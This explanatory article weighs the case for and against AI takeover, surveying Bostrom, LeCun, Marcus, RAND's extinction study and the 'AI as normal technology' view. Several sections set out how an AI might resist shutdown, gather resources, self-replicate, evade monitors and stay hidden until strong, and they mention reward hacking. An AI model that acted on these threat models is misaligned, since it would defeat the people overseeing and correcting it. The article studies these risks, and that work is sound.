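# Is a machine takeover a realistic future? The case that AI is limited and can be steered, and the case for loss of control

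## What the "rise of the machines" scenario claims

The "rise of the machines" is a scenario in which people build artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes their control and then takes power from humanity or destroys it. It began in fiction, and computer scientists and philosophers later turned it into an argument about what advanced AI could and would do. In January 2015 Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, published a short essay against that argument. He wrote that machine rule was not a likely future and that people should instead discuss how to build machines that make society better. People still disagree about whether he was right. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that the people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. PBS News Hour reported that his post drew more than 70 million views.

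### From a stage play to a theory

The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R.* (1920), a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek in which a factory sells artificial workers to the whole world until they revolt and exterminate their makers. The name derives from *robota*, Czech for the forced labour of serfs. Jordan, in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’*, links the plot to Čapek's horror at the mechanised killing of the First World War. In an interview with a London magazine, Čapek complained that what the brain had produced had "escaped the control of human hands". Humanity in the play is already dying out before the revolt, since robots do the world's work and people can no longer have children.

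Alan Turing, a founder of computing, thought people should at some stage expect machines to take control. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described how this could happen. Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. This loop, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, is now called recursive self-improvement. Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" refers to the case where the loop accelerates and soon leaves human ability far behind.

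The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom centred his book *Superintelligence* (2014) on the idea of an intelligence explosion. He asked whether people, who get to make the first move, could arrange the starting conditions so as to survive it. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. In this scenario, scientists and engineers make steady progress until their programs reach human-level intelligence and set off the explosion. A single superintelligence then outwits and outcompetes everyone else.

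Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, reviewed the book and laid out the reasoning that joins these stages. Bostrom treats the growth of a system's intelligence as a ratio:

rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty of further improvement

While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as they can add staff and money. After a crossover point, the system does most of the work of improving itself, and effort grows with its intelligence. Intelligence then grows exponentially if further improvements stay equally difficult, but only linearly, with no explosion, if the difficulty rises in step with intelligence. Much of the disagreement over the intelligence explosion is about how fast the difficulty rises.

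The scenario needs further premises to get from a very intelligent machine to a dominant one. People can copy and edit software and give it more memory, which they cannot do with a brain, so one project might gain a large enough lead over its rivals to get its way worldwide. Bostrom offers two theses about what such a machine would want. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so an agent as clever as Einstein might care only about counting blades of grass. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would find some of the same means useful, among them self-preservation and the acquisition of resources. Together, the theses imply that a machine with a harmless-sounding goal and no malice may still have reason to resist shutdown and to gather resources that people need.

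Bostrom hedged much of this scenario. He did not rule out a slow rise to superintelligence, and he thought the outcome could be anything from extremely good to human extinction.

### The open letter and Littman's reply

In early January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's existence, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. An open letter followed. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice dated 11 January from a Cambridge research centre whose founders signed the letter, reports over 70 signatories. Four days later the entrepreneur Elon Musk announced a $10 million gift for research in line with the letter, as Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, noted at the time.

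The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is mild. It recommends research on making AI "robust and beneficial", expresses hope that AI might help end disease and poverty, and briefly mentions "potential pitfalls". It doesn't mention machines killing or ruling anyone, and the closest it comes is the line "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Bostrom, Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of the field who now disagree sharply about the danger. Headlines were less restrained, with one saying that AI experts had pledged to protect humanity from machines.

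Those headlines prompted Littman's essay *'Rise of the Machines' is Not a Likely Future*, which appeared on the news site Live Science on 28 January. It opened by calling a world in which superintelligent machines enslave or destroy humanity "purely science fiction". Littman wrote that AI has risks and benefits like every other technology, and that fear should not guide the research. Turning to Bostrom's stages, he agreed that steady progress was under way, but he thought manufacturing cost, physics and the theory of computation made an intelligence explosion impossible. He regarded the dominant superintelligence as a philosophical exercise.

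He then turned to the risks he thought deserved the attention: trading algorithms that crash the economy, power grids that overreact to fluctuations and black out large areas, and biases in universities and industry that keep under-represented groups from helping to steer the technology. He argued that these risks should play a central role in how people develop and deploy new ideas. He ended by welcoming an open discussion of how to make AI robust and beneficial and how to engineer systems that improve society.

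That last wish nearly repeats the letter's wording, and Littman acknowledged that many colleagues he respected had signed it. He objected to the Future of Life Institute, which he thought wanted to reorganise AI research around the prospect of a runaway machine, and to reporters who read the letter as an admission that researchers might be building something nobody could control.

### The terms of the argument

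The signatories of 2015 wrote about "intelligent agents", meaning any system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. The vocabulary has since become more specific. Most current AI products rest on a large language model, a system that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict and produce text. "AI agent" now means an AI model that someone has set up to take actions over many steps, such as running code or using websites, rather than only answer questions.

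Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, within acceptable limits. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that over 100 experts helped to shape, describes how alignment can fail without anyone intending harm. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that fit its training but wasn't the one the researchers intended. A related failure is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a task in a way its designers did not intend, such as cheating on the test.

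Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems whose actions matter to them. In misuse, the other broad path to catastrophe in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), people deliberately turn AI into a weapon. Writers use the phrase "loss of control" very loosely. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared definitions in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* and found that some treat the loss as permanent, while others allow for recovery. A bill before the US Senate would broaden the term to include a system that departs from its operators' rules.

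Stix and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Apollo Research, propose three degrees of loss of control, based on how much harm an event does and how hard it is to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great expense. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be, such as human extinction. An agent that escapes a test environment and runs until an engineer shuts it down an hour later would be a deviation. Such an event may also be a warning of something worse, but using the term "loss of control" for both is not evidence that it is.

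### Takeover and gradual disempowerment

Littman was writing about takeover, a loss of control in which AI systems seize power against human resistance. A different account has gained support since then. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a future in which people hand over decisions step by step until they cannot take them back, without any machine rebelling or any sudden jump in AI ability.

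They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well today partly because people steer them deliberately, through votes and consumer choice, and partly because these systems need people in order to run. If that need disappears, the incentive to serve people weakens. A government that relies on taxes from AI profits has less reason to heed its citizens than one that relies on taxes from their wages, and a firm that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose to a competitor that does not. Wealth might grow in the meantime, which would make the change hard to notice. Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish "active" loss of control, where AI systems undermine human control, from "passive" loss of control, where over-reliance on AI erodes it.

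Evidence against one of these futures may not count against the other. If an intelligence explosion is impossible, the fastest route to takeover is ruled out, but gradual disempowerment doesn't depend on one. A reliable off switch would stop a rebellious machine but wouldn't help a country that relied on AI too heavily to turn it off. Slow adoption of AI by hospitals and courts counts against gradual disempowerment but has little bearing on the risk from a system that acts without permission. A long stall in AI's abilities would make both futures less likely. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technical progress as an assumption they share.

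### Four questions

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control: AI systems must have sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives them the opportunity. The dispute divides into four questions once Littman's concern for steering the technology is added and human resistance is made explicit.

A takeover would require AI to be skilled at planning, deception, persuasion, evading oversight and self-replication, and probably to combine several of these skills over long periods outside the laboratory. Experts disagree about which combination would be enough. Littman's case against the intelligence explosion bears on whether AI could become this capable.

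A system's ability to take control does not settle whether it would act against people's wishes. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in Scientific American, thought that stories of machine tyranny project an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and that a very able machine might have no desire to dominate anyone. Bostrom's two theses address this objection because they require only that the machine has a goal and that people stand in its way. The system also does not have to be misaligned by accident, since somebody could instruct it to undermine control.

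Whether an AI could take over despite human resistance depends largely on what people have connected it to and what they allow it to do. A customer-service chatbot has few opportunities to take control, while an agent with access to cloud computing has at least part of what it would need to copy itself. People would also try to shut down an AI that attempted a takeover.

People can try to direct how AI develops through laws, safety research, and their own choices about what to build and where to use it. But commercial and strategic pressures push developers to deploy early and spend less on safeguards.

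A takeover happens only if all four steps go badly, so a sceptic can reject the scenario by firmly ruling out any one of them. If each step had a 50 percent chance of going badly, given that the earlier ones had, the chance of a takeover would be about 6 percent. Gradual disempowerment requires only that AI become better value than people across most kinds of work and that people fail to direct the change. Hostile action and resistance are largely irrelevant to it.

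### "Not now", "not soon" and "never"

People who call a takeover unrealistic may mean that it can't happen now, that it won't happen soon, or that it will never happen. The first is a claim about existing systems, which tests can support or refute. Bengio and colleagues made it in February 2026, when they judged that AI showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but at levels too low for loss of control. They wrote before that summer's incidents and left the timing of future risk open. The second is a forecast that depends on trends and on guesses about missing breakthroughs, and the third needs an argument from principle.

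Littman has held more than one of these positions. In his essay, he argues that an intelligence explosion will never happen. In a later interview, which Kaufman summarised in *Conversation with Michael Littman*, he took the "not soon" position. He thought machines as smart as people would probably arrive eventually, but that they were many breakthroughs away, too far off for useful work on the danger. Brundage complained in 2015 that opinion pieces kept answering Bostrom with "not now" by listing the limits of present AI, which does not address Bostrom's claim that making future systems safe might take decades of preparation.

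Claims made in December 2026 that AI is still limited must hold for current systems, and even recent descriptions are out of date. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The best agents now often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. In mathematics, AI has progressed from solving olympiad problems to proving results that had been open questions for decades. More than a billion people use AI. It still makes errors on tasks that most people find easy, and developers' methods for aligning and monitoring their models are still imperfect.

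## The case that AI lacks what a takeover would need

Littman thought that cost, physics and the theory of computation would keep machines from advancing far enough to take over. Sceptics now more often point to something missing in AI itself. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, argues that language models do not understand the physical world. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador have also argued that a machine would have no wish to dominate anyone. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asks how a machine would kill every human being even if it had both the intelligence and the wish to do so. These arguments are independent, since a machine could understand the world very well and still have no wish to dominate anyone.

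### Understanding the physical world

LeCun built the convolutional neural network, which phone cameras and medical scanners still use, in the late 1980s. After 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist, he left to build an alternative to the language model. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he raised a reported $1 billion for his new company, AMI Labs, and told a Paris conference in July that language models would not lead to real intelligence. They can pass exams because they handle sequences of symbols well. But LeCun argues that a four-year-old has learned more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

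AMI is building what LeCun calls world models. A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, while a world model learns to predict what will happen next in a physical scene, including the effects of the system's own actions. A small child knows that pushing a cup at the edge of a table will send it to the floor. A robot with a good world model could compare the likely results of several movements before making any of them, and so cope with situations it wasn't trained for. Language models are trained on many descriptions of events like a cup falling, but LeCun thinks descriptions are not enough.

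In October 2026 LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Eleven days later, at a round table on industrial AI in Seoul, he said that current AI is not smart enough to control people, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. Outside mathematics and software, he said, it only reproduces knowledge people have already built up. He expects AI to improve gradually and in many fields, so he rules out the sudden arrival of a superhuman system that controls everyone. He added that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft.

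Robots are the obvious test of LeCun's claim about the physical world, but not every success would count against it. In Seoul he asked for a robot that can do things it was not trained to do, which rules out a machine that repeats one practised job on a production line. A general-purpose language model that could guide an unfamiliar robot through a variety of new tasks would come much closer, since it is hard to see how a model with no grasp of bodies and objects could do that. If such a model succeeded often but failed at many of the tasks, the result would fit a weaker claim than LeCun's, namely that language models have some physical understanding but are much better with text.

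LeCun makes a large exception for mathematics and software. The blogger Alexander (2026) notes in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that an internal OpenAI model recently solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid motion. Nobody had a solution for the model to reproduce. If AI can find new knowledge in one field, LeCun needs to explain why it couldn't do so in others. One plausible reason is that computers can check a proof or a program quickly, which lets developers train a model on enormous numbers of attempts, whereas a claim in biology may take months to test in a laboratory. Pinker has similarly argued that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. That would slow AI down in fields where checking is slow, but would do little to slow it in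 computing.

Computing matters a good deal for a takeover. Breaking into a network, copying a program to another machine and avoiding a monitor are all software tasks, and much of AI research is mathematics and code. So the fields where LeCun grants that AI does something new include some that worry his opponents most. An AI that handles physical objects poorly would need people or robots to run a power station for it, which is a real limit, but only on what it could do alone.

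A system can also win despite glaring gaps in its abilities. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, which easily beats every human player but in certain rare positions has limitations that someone who has just learned the rules can see. By the same reasoning, an AI might fail at visual puzzles that most people find easy but outdo them at everything else. AI's failures therefore do not show that it is harmless, unless they show that it lacks an ability that a takeover requires.

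LeCun's forecast of gradual progress is harder to test. Predictions that language models were about to stall have a poor record. Alexander recalls a debate in 2022 in which Marcus pointed out that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not work out how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to the two already there. Pinker doubted that later models would do better, but GPT-4 answered correctly. In 2023 Pinker observed that models then could not infer that a person alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no good argument that it will do so just short of human ability. He adds that the models best at translation also tend to be best at sonnets and forecasting, often without special training in either. These were mostly tests of language, so they do not refute LeCun on the physical world, but they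 do suggest that gains spread from field to field faster than his picture implies.

Even if LeCun is right about the pace, gradual progress can still lead to machines far more capable than people, though it would give people warning and time to react. He also believes engineers can close the gap in AI's understanding of the world, since his company, AMI, is working to do so. If AMI succeeds, that gap will no longer be a reason for calm, and his confidence will have to depend on good design and on the claim that machines have no urge to rule.

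### The wish to dominate

Zador and LeCun made that claim in the 2019 Scientific American article *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, so the goal itself has to come from somewhere else. In animals it came from natural selection, which gave even the simplest organisms a drive to survive and reproduce. Intelligence also helped individuals gain rank among our often violent primate ancestors, and Zador and LeCun think this history leads people to confuse being clever with wanting to be in charge. AI systems did not evolve, so they have no survival instinct unless somebody gives them one.

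Zador and LeCun argue from other intelligent animals that the drive to dominate goes with testosterone more than with intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in close groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not compete for rank. Zador and LeCun add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest. A species descended from elephants might have associated intelligence with cooperation.

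This argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks a sufficiently clever machine must want to rule, but few of the scenario's serious defenders think so. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals, just as Zador and LeCun do. The defenders disagree with Zador and LeCun because they think a system with no instinct for power may still seek it as a means to some other goal. In an interview reported by Ma (2026) in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Hinton said that an AI much smarter than people would often take control "because that's the way to get stuff done".

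Zador and LeCun do not address this reply. They rely on people to choose the goals, and they cite the First Law of Robotics, the rule in Isaac Asimov's fiction that a robot may not injure a human being. In many of Asimov's stories, such rules go wrong. Developers have the same trouble, as the coin experiment showed.

The 2019 argument also predates today's chatbots. Language models did not evolve, but they learn from the writing of people, who did, and that writing is full of ambition and self-preservation. *Imitation learning is probably existentially safe*, however, argues that a system trained only to imitate people would very likely not gain total control over humanity, because no person ever has. The paper limits this claim to imitators and accepts that other kinds of AI may be dangerous. Developers first train current models to imitate people, but then reward them for completing tasks,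 and the paper's argument does not cover what the models learn in that later stage.

A more recent version of the missing-motive argument separates understanding the world from steering it. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, published in Reason, disputes the definition of intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world, which makes every intelligent system an agent from the outset. An economist can understand a market without directing it, and Google Maps can predict a commute without driving the car. To steer, a system needs feedback, memory, some means of acting and persistent goals. The distinction is sound and fits a bare language model that answers one question and stops. It fits an AI agent less well, because developers give agents a record of their earlier steps, tools to act with, and feedback on the results. Agents usually lack persistent goals, since they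 normally work on a task that a person has set and that comes to an end. How reassuring this is depends on how long the tasks become and what agents do to finish them.

### A route to the death of everyone

Marcus sets both of these disputes aside. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) appeared on 10 September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, told the broadcaster Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus assumes for the sake of argument that machines are trying to take over the world, that they are superintelligent, and that nobody can unplug them. He does not believe the first of present systems or of any coming soon, and he thinks the second is not true yet but presumably will be. Even under these assumptions, he argues, those who warn of extinction would still have to explain how the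 motive and the intelligence lead to the complete annihilation of the species. He writes that he has never seen any of them deal with that question in a sophisticated way.

The best attempt he knows of is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, but he finds its account of the extinction itself unconvincing. He complains that such writers imagine a war between humans and machines while knowing very little about how wars work, and that they constantly underestimate people.

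Marcus concedes that Coxon is in a position to say what staff at OpenAI and Anthropic believe, and he agrees that the companies suffer from hubris. He says AI is already doing harm, and he considers the concentration of power in a few AI firms highly dangerous. In another post from the same week, quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, he disputed Coxon's timing but called his account of the laboratories plausible and disconcerting. Marcus already doubted extinction in 2023, when he told Jammot (2023), in *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, that he was not very concerned for now because the scenarios "are not that concrete". AI has improved enormously since then, but he can still make that complaint because it didn't depend on what the models could do.

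The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* lists the book's explicit premises: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect, and every existing plan to prevent this will fail. Marcus's complaint concerns the first premise. In If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer it with an analogy. Nobody can predict the moves of the chess engine Stockfish without playing at least as well as it does, but anyone can predict that it will win. On this view, only a superintelligence could supply the exact route that a sceptic asks for.

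That is a fair reply to anyone who treats the lack of a detailed plan as proof of safety. But the chess prediction is easy because the two players start with equal forces. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, tested what happens when they don't. Titotal is an ordinary online player with a rating of about 1,100 on the Elo scale, which chess players use to measure strength. The version of Stockfish in the test has an estimated rating of 3,549. The standard Elo formula gives the weaker player's expected score from the gap D between two ratings:

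expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400))

With a gap of 2,449 points this comes to about one in 1.3 million. Titotal then removed pieces from Stockfish's side and played again.

| Pieces removed from Stockfish | titotal's advantage in material | titotal's approximate win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 30% | 90% |
| Two bishops | 18% | 50% |
| One rook | 14% | 2% |

Playing with an extra queen, titotal avoided blunders and traded pieces at every chance until Stockfish had too few left to set traps. When Stockfish was missing only a knight, titotal lost every game.

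So a large enough advantage in resources can beat a huge advantage in skill, and humanity would begin with armies, power stations and the buildings that house the computers. Titotal does not claim to know how large the advantage would have to be. The real world has secrets, new inventions and allies who change sides, all of which favour the cleverer party. An extra queen also helps only a player who knows the game well enough to use it. As a child, titotal often lost to their father, a strong player who had given up his queen. One reader objected that an intelligent machine would not reveal itself while it was weak, so people might not learn of the contest until they had lost their advantage. This makes early detection very important, a problem that doesn't arise in chess because both players always see the whole board.

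*The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, published by Understanding AI, raises a further doubt about the analogy. Battles and elections may be so complex that nobody, however clever, could fully predict or control them. If so, extra intelligence would help in such contests but would not guarantee victory. Lawfare's review of the book likewise says that Yudkowsky and Soares leave questions open, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

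At least one group outside the camp Marcus criticises has examined his question carefully. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician and described the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). Their hypothesis was that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and they tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, setting aside whether it would want to.

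The team concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, which are too few to irradiate all farmland. Disease was more worrying. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave over 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. But the team thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, though an AI would still have to deal with communities that cut themselves off. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction either, but a few hundred megatons of greenhouse gases much stronger than carbon dioxide would.

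The team found four things an AI would need in every case: the aim of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to win human help and stay hidden long enough, and the ability to keep going after the people who maintained it had died. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be immensely difficult to cause and could not happen by accident, but that it is not absurd to think AI could cause it. The difficulty supports Marcus's position, but he cannot easily maintain that the question has no serious answer.

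Yudkowsky and Soares would deny that an AI has to aim for a takeover. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they describe the most likely outcome as an AI that uses up the Earth's resources in pursuit of some other end and wipes out humanity in the process. To do this, an AI would have to command industry on a planetary scale, so it would already need to have taken control.

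The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that studies such threats, criticises the RAND work on this point in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Conquerors seldom kill everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 percent of the country's nine million. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and at any speed. The comparison is weak in one respect, because the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country and could carry out further threats. An AI would need comparable force, which the Observatory suggests it might get by hiring or deceiving people.

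The objection still shows a limit of Marcus's argument. He has a strong case against the claim that everyone will die, particularly for 2030, but a takeover could leave most people alive. According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, advocates of AI safety widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to dominate the world, but even they are more divided on whether extinction would follow.

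### "Superintelligence" as a term

Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning now at the French research institute Inria, objects to the vocabulary of the debate. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview for the newspaper *Libération* on 4 October 2026, Cerf (2026) suggested that Jordan found the concept of superintelligence absurd. Jordan preferred to call it a science-fiction term. He does not mind people discussing it as science fiction, but he thinks that when it becomes the dominant way of talking about AI, it seriously harms the technology's development, young people and the outlook of whole countries. He had warned in 2019 that even "artificial intelligence" was a misleading name that would cause hysteria, and he prefers to treat the technology as an economic and social phenomenon.

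He thinks such ideas harm engineering because people absorbed in them neglect the discipline of building products that work for real users. He says chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how bad they could get, and he blames that summer's incidents on this kind of practice.

Jordan also disputes the reasoning behind the term. According to him, Hinton believes that scientists have worked out how the brain functions and can reproduce it in silicon, copy it without limit, and combine what the copies learn until growth becomes exponential. Jordan finds none of these steps credible. But people can already copy software freely, and engineers built today's models without first understanding how the brain functions. The exponential growth is the doubtful part, and Jordan doesn't argue against it in the interview.

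A word's origin in fiction does not determine whether the thing it names can exist. "Robot" came from a play, and factories now use robots. Jordan's point about engineering is stronger, because a company can run careless experiments whether or not superintelligence is possible. But that does not mean talk of extreme risk always draws people away from sound engineering. Jordan himself makes an exception for Bengio, who shares the fear and, in Jordan's words, "does things that directly focus on safety".

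### Remarks about motives

Much of what these critics say in public is about their opponents. LeCun told Forlini that many people in AI safety have "an agenda to push", and he called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded". Jordan told Cerf that the companies' calls for regulation were theatre and that researchers who resign in protest know they will attract attention. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, puts the chance of an AI doomsday at zero and suspects that those who predict one have something to gain.

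None of this is evidence about whether a takeover could happen. The sceptics are open to the same suspicion, since Huang sells the chips that AI companies buy and LeCun's company is betting against the language models of the firms he criticises. Some of the fear is sincere. Marcus quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent and says the company has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Marcus believes that people at these companies mean what they say, but he thinks they know little about how the world works outside their own field.

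## The case that institutions will set the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against the takeover scenario. Unlike LeCun, who expects language models to fall short, they accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. But they argue that people and organisations determine how fast those capabilities change the world and how much power AI systems receive.

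"AI as Normal Technology" counts even electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. The paper rejects the idea of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and possibly superintelligent. It describes today's AI as normal technology, predicts that this will hold for the foreseeable future, and advises treating AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. In its view, this requires neither drastic policies nor scientific breakthroughs. It expects the economic and social transformation to take decades, and calls this the median outcome without giving probabilities. It treats AI acting on its own as a smaller concern than people using AI in ways that deepen inequality, extend surveillance or weaken democracy.

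### Four stages at different speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of a technology from the laboratory into society into four stages. Invention produces a new method, and innovation turns the method into products. People then start to use the products, and finally organisations, laws and habits adapt to them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan illustrates the stages with software. The language model is the method, a code editor with AI built in is the product, and early adopters use it to make simple apps. The adaptation might be "extreme personalization".

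Electricity shows how slow the last stage can be. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they rebuilt their factories around the production line, which also meant changing how they hired, trained and supervised workers. They had to learn this by experiment, industry by industry.

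Turning a method into a product is also slow where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human player within a few hours. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, since better software lets them drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. That loop took over two decades because developers could not safely make each round much more ambitious than the last. Narayanan and Kapoor add that much of what an organisation knows is not written down. They also argue that new knowledge about medicines or economic policy requires experiments on people, which societies will not let anyone scale up quickly.

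In an earlier study, Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. They say this lag is largely due to safety concerns, because complex models are harder to check in advance. Their main example of what can go wrong comes from hospitals.

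### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients are more likely to survive it if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic medical records, released a tool that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals installed it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the tool's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays, 7 percent of which involved sepsis. It measured accuracy by the area under the curve, the chance that the tool gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it. A coin toss would achieve 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. Epic's tool achieved 0.63, well below the figure its developer had reported. According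 to a summary by Patient Safety Solutions, the tool missed 67 percent of sepsis cases, and only 12 percent of its alerts were correct. In 1,000 such stays, about 70 patients would have sepsis. The tool would catch 23 of them, miss 47, and raise a false alarm for nearly 160 others.

The two accuracy figures differed partly because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. One of the researchers explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he thought were too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The tool also treated antibiotics as a warning sign, so its score could rise after a doctor had already begun to treat an infection.

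Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. Its area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case due to appear within 12 hours. The score at which the new version caught 60 percent of cases was 14 out of 100 at one health system and 37 at another, so each has to choose its own alert threshold. The new version also cannot give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count. At one site this excluded 30 percent of sepsis cases, and how soon a count is ready depends on the hospital's staff and laboratory.

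These results support much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say. The developer's performance figure did not predict how well the tool would work on the ward, and better software did not remove the need for local work. But the tool's history fits less well with the idea that safety concerns make hospitals slow to adopt. Hundreds of hospitals adopted a poor tool before outsiders had tested it thoroughly, and Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly install such tools without checking them on their own patients. Hospitals were then slow to correct the mistake. In August 2025, four years after the first study, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version. Patients had some protection because the tool only raised alerts, and doctors still decided on treatment.

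### AI that needs no reorganisation

Two weeks before the essay appeared, a group now called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI outperforms people at almost every task within two years and, in one of two endings, kills most of humanity. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, argues in the group's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), that Epic's tool belongs to an earlier kind of AI. A hospital had to buy the tool, connect it to patient records and train staff to use it, whereas a doctor can consult a chatbot without asking anybody.

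Alexander cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. He thinks AI spreads quickly because it is general and in some ways resembles a person, so a lawyer can use it much as he would a paralegal. If so, AI may never need anything like the rebuilding of the factories. He also thinks the boldest users set the pace, even if hospitals are cautious. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update that Alexander describes as untested. Its owners briefly took it down, and millions then went on using it.

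Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, answered that the deployment of a capability matters less than its diffusion, meaning how many people use it, how much and for what. A company can deploy a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but nearly a year after OpenAI added models that reason at length to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users were using them on any given day. Most doctors in one American survey used AI, often to transcribe notes, but only about 12 percent asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent a year earlier. Malpractice law and professional codes discourage doctors from letting AI make the decision.

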